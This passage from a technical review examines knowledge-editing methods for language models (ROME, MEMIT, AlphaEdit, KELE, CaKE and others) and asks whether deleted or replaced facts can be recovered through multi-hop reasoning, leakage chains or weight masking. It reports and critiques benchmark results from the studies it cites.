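Newer methods do somewhat better. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 839 of the popular edits on Llama 3. ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation and 36.1% on relation specificity, and AlphaEdit scored 60.5% and 55.7%. These figures are not comparable with those from 2023, because the researchers edited a set of generated, related facts along with each requested one, which ought to make the test easier. Their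 method, which plans the targets for all these facts together and rejects edits that look too risky, scored 72.1% and 72.4%.

### Working the deleted fact out again

After the Louvre's location is deleted from a model, a user can still infer it if the model retains the facts that the Louvre adjoins the Tuileries Garden and that the garden is in Paris. Similarly, deleting a woman's private address achieves little if the model still reveals that she lives above a certain bakery and gives the bakery's address.

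Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, turn this into a definition. A fact is "deep edited" up to n steps, where the user chooses n, if no chain of n or fewer reasoning steps can deduce it from the knowledge the model retains. With n = 1, only the direct question is tested, so the Louvre deletion would pass, but it would fail at n = 2.

To test an edit, one needs a map of the facts around it. ThinkEval builds a separate map for a model as follows.

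1. The unedited model turns the fact into a question and answers it. If the answer is wrong, a person rewrites the question or the triple, and discards it after several failures.
2. The model then answers the same question step by step, which makes it mention connected facts. Asked about Harry Potter's school, it might say that he belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts.
3. The model breaks this text into fact triples. People remove the false ones and add any that are missing.
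4. Each new triple goes through the same process, and the graph grows. Software then collects the chains of up to five facts that lead from the subject to the original answer.

Baser and colleagues used ThinkEval to build KnowGIC, a benchmark of 1,406 chains. The tester asks about each link in a chain separately, whereas a multi-hop question makes the model connect the facts itself.

Their measure of leakage is called Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR). For a chain of n questions, let R be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the expected answer at each step, and R′ the same product for the edited model. Then

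IFR = Σ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ ÷ Σ 1 / √nᵢ

where the sums run over all chains for which R is not zero. If the unedited model always answers both Louvre questions correctly, and the edited one mentions the Tuileries four times out of five and always places them in Paris, this chain's ratio is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The factor 1/√n gives a short chain more weight than a long one.

In one case study, Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3. Efficacy was perfect, yet 80 of 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. Leakage was 0.81 for two-step chains, 0.74 for three steps, 0.48 for four and 0.40 for five. Even the direct question had a leakage of 0.20, meaning that one of the five sampled replies gave the original answer. The paper's overall figure is 0.78, but its formula gives about 0.63 for these values.

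The table shows the results for the whole benchmark. Preservation is the same before-and-after ratio, averaged over single facts in the graph that are not about the edited subject. RECT and PRUNE are methods that restrain the weight changes to limit side effects.

| Method | Llama 3: leakage | Llama 3: preservation | Qwen2.5: leakage | Qwen2.5: preservation | GPT-2 XL: leakage | GPT-2 XL: preservation |
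|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| RECT | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| PRUNE | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

ROME leaks least on every model, but probably not because it deletes facts more thoroughly. Damage to any link in a chain lowers the leakage score, even a link that should stay, such as Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts, so a model that had lost every fact would score zero. On Llama 3, ROME kept about 0.69 of the surrounding facts. If five links each survived independently at that rate, the whole chain would survive about 0.15 of the time (0.69⁵). The measured leakage for five-step chains was 0.06, so general damage alone could account for most of the drop from 1. Baser and colleagues also suspect over-editing.

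An edit can do well on both measures by breaking only the first link in each chain, the one about Harry Potter himself. The model would then lose the facts about his house, friends and teachers, but the preservation score would not fall, because it leaves out facts about the edited subject.

The benchmark has 1,406 chains but seems to test only 24 edits, since it has 24 one-step chains and every efficacy score is a multiple of 1/24. Some of those edits failed (five for MEMIT on Llama 3), but their chains still count towards leakage. Four- and five-step chains carry 68% of the total weight in the formula because there are so many of them. Qwen2.5 answered only 81% of the questions correctly before any editing, perhaps because Baser and colleagues used Llama 3 to extract the facts. Every edit replaced an answer, so there are no ThinkEval results yet for edits that remove a fact without replacing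 it.

Leakage scores can still understate the risk, because an attacker needs the model only for facts that are hard to find elsewhere. If the edited model forgets where the Tuileries are, it can no longer complete the inference and the score falls, but an attacker can look up the location on a map.

### Damage to facts that should stay

On the relation specificity questions in RippleEdits, GPT-2 XL was correct only 38% of the time after a single ROME edit, though it had answered all of them correctly before. This fits ROME's algebra, in which an edit acts on the subject's key whatever the question is.

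Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar level of damage in GPT-J. In the table, propagation is the share of related facts that changed as they should. Loss is the share of facts that should have stayed the same but that the model stopped answering correctly after the edit.

| Method | Propagation (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
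| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |

AlphaEdit's result looks odd given its high preservation scores in ThinkEval, but the results probably differ because the two tests cover different facts. AlphaEdit protects the outputs for a large sample of other keys, which helps preserve facts about other subjects, and ThinkEval's score counts only those facts. The 2026 test includes other attributes of the edited subject, such as a footballer's nationality, which depend on the key that the edit changes.

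Editing can also damage unrelated facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this damage using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Perplexity on other facts hardly changed after one ROME edit, but after 50 edits the reported increases ranged from 65 to over 1,000. With MEMIT, the change stayed within about 4 even after 200 edits.

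Wang and colleagues conclude that an edit mainly harms facts whose internal vectors resemble those of the edited fact, whether or not the facts are related. Their ROME results don't support this. After 50 edits to closely connected facts, the increase was 82 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and 90 for facts with no similarity link to them. When the facts are grouped by factual connection instead, the increase falls from 99 for direct neighbours to 65 for unconnected facts. After that many edits, ROME seems to have damaged the model as a whole.

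### Deleting facts about popular subjects

A developer might expect requests to delete facts about well-known people, and a model has many other facts about them. In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of deleting facts from small models trained only on invented facts, which let them control everything the models learned.

Takahashi and colleagues made two knowledge graphs, each with 200 entities and 50 types of relation. Connections were spread fairly evenly in one, while in the other a few entities had very many connections and most had few, as in real-world networks. They wrote the facts as three-word sentences, gave every entity and relation five interchangeable names, and trained models with the GPT-2 design and 6, 12 or 24 layers. The models learned about 99% of the facts. The researchers then used ROME to replace one answer with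 a special "deleted" entity and measured how much accuracy fell across all the facts in the graph.

In the uneven graph, the fall correlated strongly with the subject's number of connections (0.93, 0.99 and 0.75 for the three model sizes). In the even graph, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.30, but subjects there varied much less in popularity, so there was less variation to correlate with the fall.

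The paper calls the side effects catastrophic, but the largest fall in accuracy was 1.13 percentage points and the average fall was below 0.1 points. Takahashi and colleagues reply that even a small share of a real model's knowledge amounts to many facts. Their argument assumes that the affected share would stay the same in a larger model. In a graph of 200 entities, one popular entity accounts for a sizeable part of what the model has learned, whereas even the most famous person accounts for a tiny part of what a large language model has learned.

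The correlation may also arise simply because popular subjects have more facts to lose. If a ROME edit puts every other fact about its subject at equal risk, a subject with 40 facts will lose more of them than a subject with four, even if no single fact is more fragile. Measuring the loss per fact would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, after deleting a fact about a popular subject, the other facts about that subject are the first ones to check.

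RippleEdits also found that, after ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was much lower for popular subjects (5.5%) than for random ones (53.8%).

### Why some related facts move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of two facts that would predict whether editing one also updates the other. They chose the gradient of an answer's probability, which gives the direction in which to move all the weights to make that answer more likely. For facts x and y with questions q and answers a, their measure is

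GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

A short calculation shows why this might matter for deletion. Suppose a developer lowers the probability of "Paris" for the Louvre by a small step of size ε against its gradient, so that the weights change by −ε∇P(x). To a first approximation, the probability of another answer then changes by

−ε ∇P(x) · ∇P(y) = −ε ‖∇P(x)‖ ‖∇P(y)‖ GradSim(x, y)

As "Paris" becomes less likely, so do answers with similar gradients, while answers with unrelated gradients don't change, regardless of how the facts are logically related. ROME and MEMIT do not take small gradient steps through all the weights, so for these methods the formula is only a reason to look for a connection between gradient similarity and which answers change.

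Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit the popular facts in RippleEdits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. For related facts that should have changed, GradSim correlated with how well they changed, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. The points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each cluster.

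After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language. The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, so the edit changed both completions even though the statements contradict each other. (The paper's abstract associates such failures with very low GradSim, but the paper reports high GradSim for negation.) In Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, the same fact had nearly unrelated gradients in the two languages, and an edit in one seldom carried over to the other. A developer who deletes a fact in English should therefore test the deletion in other languages too.

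For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation. Huang and colleagues' 2026 study broadly agrees. In GPT-J, facts that were entangled in the parameters after pretraining tended to update together under most methods tested, but entanglement was less strongly linked to damage. Damage rose when the facts to preserve had keys close to the edited one, and when they were densely packed. The share a(k) in ROME's formula would predict the effect of key proximity. Neither study intervened on the gradients or keys, so neither shows that similarity causes the ripples.

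### What should change when nothing replaces the fact?

Updating a fact can determine how related facts should change. For example, an edit that records Messi's move to Inter Miami should also change the model's answer about which league he plays in. But if a developer only removes "the Louvre is in Paris", it is unclear what the model should output about the Louvre's nearest metro station.

Philosophers have studied this problem for decades as belief revision. In the classical theory, removing a belief without adopting its opposite is called contraction. Two premises that together imply the removed belief cannot both stay, so a reasoner who stops believing that the Louvre is in Paris must also stop believing either that the Louvre is next to the Tuileries or that the Tuileries is in Paris. Logic does not determine which belief to give up. The usual advice is to give up the one with the least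 explanatory power and the least information, but no single theory of how to decide this is generally accepted.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing inherits these difficulties. One of the twelve problems they list is that denying a true fact leaves many possible worlds open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could plausibly live in several other places, and there would be little reason to think one more likely than another. Because nobody can say what probabilities an edited model should give to the alternatives, its answers can't be marked right or wrong.

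Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model on sentences about an artificial world where, for example, a person's place of education affects the odds of each occupation. This let them use a separate statistical model to compute exactly what a rational reasoner should conclude from the training text plus one edit. They made the edits by fine-tuning with a rank-one change to MLP matrices. The edited model always gave the requested answer, but when an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same subject, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time.

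That 1% depends on an unusual idea of what the model should have concluded. In one test, the edit gives Grace Stone Coates a different university, and the ideal reasoner changes her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, because in the artificial world those odds depend only on a person's education. In real life, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The model was also tiny, and it handled "and", "or" and "not" incoherently even before the edit.

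For deletion, a practical standard can leave most of these questions open. A model that answers "I don't know" about the Louvre's location only has to avoid revealing it, and does not need a consistent alternative world in which the museum is somewhere else. Hase and colleagues point out that a sensible agent satisfices, meaning that it does not pursue every consequence of a new observation at the expense of its other goals. They are discussing the effort of keeping beliefs coherent, but the point applies to developers too. A developer could find the chains of up to n steps that lead to the deleted fact, for some chosen n, and break each one where it does the least harm. For the Louvre, that means removing the fact that it is next to the Tuileries, rather than the location of the Tuileries, which supports many other facts and appears on maps.

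Such a standard still needs a rule for clues that suggest an answer without implying it, such as the fact that the Louvre is a French museum. A reasonable rule is that people questioning the edited model should be no better at finding the answer than people questioning a model that never had the fact. Breaking the chains can also be hard to do without losing useful facts. For Harry Potter, even n = 2 means dealing with 20 indirect chains, and many run through facts about him that most users would want the model to keep.

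## Why do multi-step questions bring back the original fact?

After an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, a model will answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the edited model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. This question has two steps, or hops. The model has to recall that Picasso was Spanish and then recall the capital of Spain, a country not mentioned in the question.

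The standard test for such questions is MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2023. Each record contains a chain of facts, one or more edits to facts in the chain, and a question about where the chain ends. A two-hop chain might be

(Barcelona, is in the country, Spain) → (Spain, has the capital, Madrid)

The edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, so the correct answer to "What is the capital of the country where Barcelona is located?" also changes from Madrid to Hartford. Many studies use a subset of 3,000 records, with 1,000 each for two-, three- and four-hop questions.

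Before any edits, GPT-J answered 42.8% of these questions correctly when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' comparison, the model gave the correct new answer to 18.1% after ROME edits and 12.3% after MEMIT edits. For records that change four facts, the figure was 2.6% with both methods.

MQuAKE has known flaws. By one count, the edited object is the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 records, as Hartford is here. A model that outputs "Hartford" whenever a prompt hints at Spain would answer these questions correctly without chaining any facts. Some new answers are also easy to guess, since GPT-J gave them 7.7% of the time before any editing.

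The original answer can also come back without the model using the edited fact. If its training text often mentioned the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, a model may answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of the tower's country, without first working out the country. Editing the country would then leave the answer unchanged, as Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaKE*. Models are also poor at chaining facts even before editing. In the paper's tests, an unedited Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) answered 79.0% of MQuAKE's single steps correctly but only 27.0% of the full questions.

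### The same fact, recalled in a different place

ROME and MEMIT change how early MLP layers respond at the last token of the subject's name. The Picasso question doesn't contain the word "Spain", so no token in it produces the key that the edit targets. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose that models recall the capital in two different ways:

- When the question names Spain, shallow MLP layers retrieve the capital at the token "Spain".
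- When the model has to work out the country, "Spain" first takes shape at the prompt's last token, in the middle layers. Deeper MLP layers then retrieve the capital there, and the edit never changed those layers.

The first test for this pattern used an unedited GPT-J and prompts it could complete correctly. With the logit lens at the last token, information about the hidden subject ("Spain") peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. The earlier peak was absent when the prompt named the subject. However, each word's probabilities were rescaled so that the highest value across the layers was 1, so even a very small probability could appear as a peak.

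They then changed the vector at the last token so that the lens gave "Spain" the lowest score in the vocabulary. In layers 17 to 19, this clearly lowered the final probability of the answer. Doing the same to an unrelated word had no significant effect in any layer.

A similar intervention on the MLP layers had its main effect in layers 17 to 21, but this is weaker evidence that those layers retrieve the capital. According to the main text, the researchers altered a layer's output and then read the answer's probability from that same output. "Spain" and "Madrid" may well have similar output vectors, so removing "Spain" could lower the probability of "Madrid" even if the layer retrieved nothing. According to a caption in the appendix, they altered the layer's input instead, which would be a better test.

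Yao and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters). While the model processed a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, they replaced the last token's representation of France with one of China. If the model uses that representation to find the currency, its answer should change to the renminbi. Such replacements produced the predicted answer in 85% of trials with Llama 3 and 97% with Qwen2.5. Replacing the representation of the relation, for example "official currency" with "capital", did so in about 56% and 55% of trials, respectively.

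If this account is right, an edit to early layers should work when the edited fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes second. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this by using PMET to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, with about 300 two-hop questions for each position. Accuracy was 64.3% when the edited fact came first ("The mayor of the capital city of Spain is") and 2.9% when it came second.

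They also counted both original and new answers across the 3,000 records. The table gives percentages for GPT-J without step-by-step reasoning. Their own method, IFMET, adds a second edit to deeper layers.

| Position of the edits in the chain | Answer counted | Unedited | PMET | IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | 38.4 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| Start | New | 6.0 | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| Middle | Original | 35.9 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
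| Middle | New | 16.9 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| End | Original | 44.3 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| End | New | 7.0 | 6.5 | 33.4 |

When PMET edited facts at the end of the chain, GPT-J still gave the original multi-hop answer nearly as often as before the edit, and it gave the new answer no more often than it had by guessing. This is good evidence that the original fact remained usable after the edit.

IFMET makes its second edit in layers 16 to 20, at the last token, using two-hop prompts such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On a smaller set of questions, it raised multi-hop accuracy from PMET's 15.9% to 28.4%. Editing early layers with two-hop prompts gave 15.1%, and editing deeper layers with ordinary prompts gave 17.7%, so the method needs both the two-hop prompts and the deeper layers. Locality fell from 78.6% to 69.9%.

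These results fit the layer account, but they probably overstate how well the repair generalises. The researchers built the two-hop prompts from facts in MQuAKE and did not mention excluding the first steps of the test questions. For edits in the middle of a chain, IFMET raised the share of new answers only when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning (19.5%, versus 14.3% for PMET). When Yao and colleagues reimplemented IFMET for Llama 3, it reached 23.2%, versus 17.6% for ROME.

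Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern with WISE, which adds its changes in late layers. On Llama 3, WISE scored 49.9% when the edited fact came first and 67.4% when it came second, while ROME scored 16.7% and 7.8%. On Qwen2.5, WISE again did much better when the edited fact came second, but ROME's two scores were close (10.6% and 8.3%).

### How much of the original fact is left over?

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, offer a different explanation. They propose that an edit leaves part of the original fact behind and that a multi-hop question reactivates it. This is compatible with the layer account, because unedited deeper layers could be where the remainder is. But their measure doesn't look at particular layers. It uses the raw score, or logit, that the edited model's final layer gives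 the original answer on the direct prompt:

Retain Score = (D_o − μ) / σ

D_o is the original answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all tokens. A Retain Score of 8 means the original answer scored eight standard deviations above the average token. In an unedited GPT-J, most Retain Scores were around 10 to 15. After ROME edits, they fell, but many were still between 5 and 10.

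To connect this with multi-hop questions, Zhang, Fang and colleagues added up the scores for the edits in each MQuAKE record and grouped the records by total. For records with higher totals, the edited model gave the original answer more often and the correct new answer less often.

This correlation may not be causal. Because the total is a sum, a record with four edits will usually score higher than a record with one, even if each edit leaves the same amount behind. The number of edits could therefore produce both trends, as Zhang, Li and colleagues' figures show. From one edit to four, ROME's accuracy fell from 23.8% to 2.6%, while the *unedited* GPT-J's accuracy on the original questions rose from 37.0% to 48.5%. Averaging the scores within each record, or comparing only records with the same number of edits, would remove this problem. A high score may also just mean that GPT-J knew the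 fact especially well and could use it in more than one way.

Their editing method, KELE, tests the idea more directly by adding an erasure term to ROME's search for the new value:

L_erase = max(0, D_o − D_k)

where D_k is the k-th highest score in the vocabulary. The term penalises the original answer until it drops to the k-th place. It resembles Patil and colleagues' Head Projection defence, but it applies only to the model's final scores. The table gives average percentages over three styles of prompt, including step-by-step reasoning.

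| Model | Answer counted | Unedited | ROME | KELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | New | 5.5 | 14.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-J | Original | 35.2 | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | New | 7.1 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original | 33.1 | 20.4 | 17.2 |

In this test, KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J while ROME edited its usual, much earlier layer, so the two methods differed in both depth and objective. Depth alone probably doesn't explain KELE's gain. When *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* moved ROME edits in GPT-J from layer 5 to later layers, average accuracy on two-hop questions fell from 16.1% to 14.6% at layer 10 and 11.6% at layer 15. However, each of those questions involved only one edit, while many MQuAKE records involve several.

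It is also unclear how much the erasure term contributed. The best setting for GPT-J was k = 1. The researchers searched from k = 0, so their software probably counts from zero, and k = 1 penalises the original answer only while it ranks first. ROME's ordinary loss already pushes the new answer above the original. If k instead counts from one, k = 1 would switch the term off, because no token can score higher than the top one.

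The best evidence that erasure matters comes from varying k, which changes only the strength of the erasure. As k rose, the model gave the original answer gradually less often. But correct answers were most common at k = 1 and then levelled off or declined, so stronger erasure suppressed the original answer without helping the model reason with the new one. Zhang, Fang and colleagues suggest that stronger erasure may have disrupted the model in other ways.

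KELE's reported locality on CounterFact is only slightly lower than ROME's, at 76.4% compared with 78.9%. But that result comes from editing layer 5 of GPT-J with k = 5. The version that did well on multi-hop questions used different settings, so its side effects are unknown.

### Writing the new fact into several layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* identifies three ways in which ROME fails on two-hop questions, all in GPT-J.

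The first reason is "hopping too late". A model has to answer the first step before it can use that answer in the second, so an edit to the first fact works best in an early layer and an edit to the second fact works best in a late one. No single layer suits both. The second reason is that edits generalise less well in deeper layers. After edits to the first fact, accuracy on a rephrased direct question fell from 92.5% at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. Finally, the model "overfits" to the edit, giving the edited object even when the question asks for something further along the chain.

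Their remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers. They run ROME on each layer separately and load all the edited matrices into one model. The results below are percentages. Accuracy is based on 240 questions for first-fact edits and 359 for second-fact edits, and locality on a separate test of 100 CounterFact records.

| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | Average | Locality |
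|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

The average rises by 15.5 points, but all of the gain comes from edits to the second fact, where the correct answer is the edited object itself. With six layers edited, the model ranks the edited object above the correct one for 83% of CounterFact's neighbouring subjects. A model that gives "Hartford" this readily will get some two-hop questions right without chaining any facts. Accuracy on the first step alone also fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, even as accuracy on the whole question rose tenfold.

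The overfitting results support this reading. The researchers counted how many more questions the model would answer correctly if they removed the edited object from its output. In the unedited model, this object had blocked 3.2% of the answers that were otherwise correct. The figure was 29.8% after an edit to layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers. (The counts behind these percentages don't match the paper's accuracy table, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

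Each ROME edit is designed to produce the new answer by itself, so combining six of them is likely to overshoot. The researchers conclude that ROME adds a stronger competing signal rather than erasing the original knowledge. They found that the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. This supports their view, but they don't report how often it would happen by chance.

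The model's writing also got worse. Its standard fluency score fell from 621 to 290, which indicates heavy repetition. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method maintains language quality.

### Training the model to use the new fact

Yao and colleagues also studied why unedited models fail to chain facts. They looked for the hidden intermediate answer, such as "Spain", at the last token of two-hop questions. When Llama 3 answered correctly, they detected it in 67.8% of cases, and it first appeared at layer 13 on average. In another group of questions, the model knew both facts but could not use the second one in any two-hop question tested. For these, they detected the intermediate answer in only 17.7% of cases, and it first appeared at about layer 21. Copying the information from the end of the first-step phrase to the last token often fixed these failures.

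Their method, CaKE, is meant to build this route through training. For each edit, another language model writes statements of the new fact and small puzzles that require it. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. In one puzzle, three people wear different colours, and the question is what citizenship the person in green holds. In another, a book covers Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the question is which page covers the person's country. Because the colours and page numbers are arbitrary, the training doesn't reveal facts used in the test. CaKE then uses LoRA to train MLP layers throughout the network.

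| Method | Llama 3: single steps | Llama 3: full questions | Qwen2.5: single steps | Qwen2.5: full questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (original answers) | 79.0 | 27.0 | 73.4 | 40.7 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 82.6 | 11.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 73.8 | 12.6 |
| LoRA on the new facts alone | 66.0 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 90.6 | 61.4 |

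The comparison with plain LoRA suggests that the puzzles make a large difference, although they also give the model more training text for each fact. CaKE had little effect on general benchmarks. For example, Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, went from 75.2% to 76.0%.

After CaKE, Llama 3 answered twice as many full questions correctly as it had before any editing. This suggests that part of the multi-hop problem is a weakness in chaining facts, separate from whatever an edit leaves behind. But the scores don't show whether CaKE removes the original fact, because they count only correct new answers. The other methods' failures also don't always mean that the original fact came back. For example, one edit changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. When asked for the capital of his country, the model answered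 "Moscow" after MEMIT and "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit.

### Models that reason in writing

If the layer account is complete, writing out the intermediate steps should help the model use the edited fact. Once the model has written "Barcelona is in Spain", the word "Spain" is in the text, and early layers can apply the edit to it as they would for a direct question about Spain.

Prompting models to reason step by step has had mixed results. For GPT-J with PMET edits at the end of the chain, adding examples of such reasoning to the prompt raised the share of new answers from 6.5% to 11.9%, but the model still gave the original answer 43.2% of the time. In Zhang, Fang and colleagues' tests of ROME, step-by-step prompts raised the share of correct new answers from 8.7% to 27.5%, but also raised the share of original answers from 13.6% to 28.7%. Unedited deeper layers cannot easily explain an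 original answer that appears after the model has written the subject's name. GPT-J may not have written the intermediate step correctly, or the text before "Spain" may have moved its key away from the one ROME edited.

GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to reason. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They let it produce up to 1,024 tokens and had another language model judge whether the answer matched the new fact.

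The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 100 zsRE facts, edited either one at a time, each in a fresh model, or in sequence. "Related" questions test whether the model can use the new fact, for example under another name or in a reversed relation. SCR is a retrieval method that puts relevant new facts in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Method | Separate edits: direct | Separate edits: related | Edits in sequence: direct | Edits in sequence: related |
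|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

Ren and colleagues conclude from a case analysis that an edited model can predict the right next token, but that its written reasoning often returns to outdated knowledge. Sometimes the model invents a plausible explanation or ignores the question. Their scores are consistent with this but don't measure how often each failure happens, because a wrong answer could be the original one, an invention or unfinished reasoning. The unedited model gave the requested answer only 3% of the time, and it is unclear how often it had a firm original answer to return to.

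General damage to the model explains some of the failures. ROME lowered the model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.7 points after 10 edits and to almost zero after 100, by which point the model had lost much more than the new facts. AlphaEdit is more informative because it left mathematical reasoning nearly intact after 100 edits, yet the model still gave the new answer to fewer than half of the direct questions.

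For comparison, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on direct zsRE questions with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), which answers without extended reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may store knowledge in a more distributed way and depend more on long contexts. They did not test either explanation separately, and the two models had different answer length limits. The SCR results show that the reasoning model could usually use a new fact given in its prompt. To measure how much of AlphaEdit's shortfall comes from the original facts, researchers could count how often the original answer appears in the written reasoning and how often it then becomes the final answer.

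## Is the original fact overwritten or only suppressed?

Rewording a question or adding a reasoning step can bring back the original answer without any change to the edited weights. A more direct test is to change those weights, without using the tested fact's original answer, and see whether the model gives that answer again. *One Mask to Rule Them All* ran this test on ROME and MEMIT and concluded that their edits suppress facts without erasing them.

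### One mask for thousands of edits

A mask K is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written Ŵ ⊙ K, keeps the weights where K is one and sets the others to zero. The researchers looked for a single mask that would undo many edits. They reasoned that if each edit relied on its own set of weights, a mask fitted to some edits would have little effect on the rest.

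They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations and trained one mask on all the edited matrices together. Training changed only the mask, and it lowered this loss:

L = β · KL + max(0, pruned − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − log(p_original / p_new))

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the unedited model's. The second penalises zeroing more than 10% of the matrix. The third disappears once the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one. Training therefore used the original answers to the training facts, but not those to the 1,700 other facts in the test. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 different edits.

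A fact counted as restored if the masked model gave the original answer a higher probability than the new one. Before masking, the original answer was more probable for at most 1.7% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits. The table gives percentages for the unseen facts. "Same top token" is the share of prompts for which the masked model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's.

| Method and model | Weights zeroed | Original answer preferred | Same top token |
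|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

The masks did not badly damage the models. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. The mask did some harm after MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3.2, raising perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5, compared with 9.5 before the edits.

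The 82% for GPT-2 XL is about as high as it could be. Meng and colleagues found that the unedited model already preferred CounterFact's false answer in 22.2% of records, so it would score about 78% on this measure if the ten relations are typical. The test therefore includes many facts the model had learned only weakly. The unedited model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.045. The mask returned the model to its earlier preferences, many of which were weak.

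### Over-attention

The researchers then asked how an edit to one layer can override a fact that the model can retrieve in several ways. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's MLP and attention outputs added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer added 0.13 to the original answer's score before the edit and 4.55 to the new answer's score after it, 35 times as much. Later attention layers then added much more to the new answer's score than they normally would. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21.

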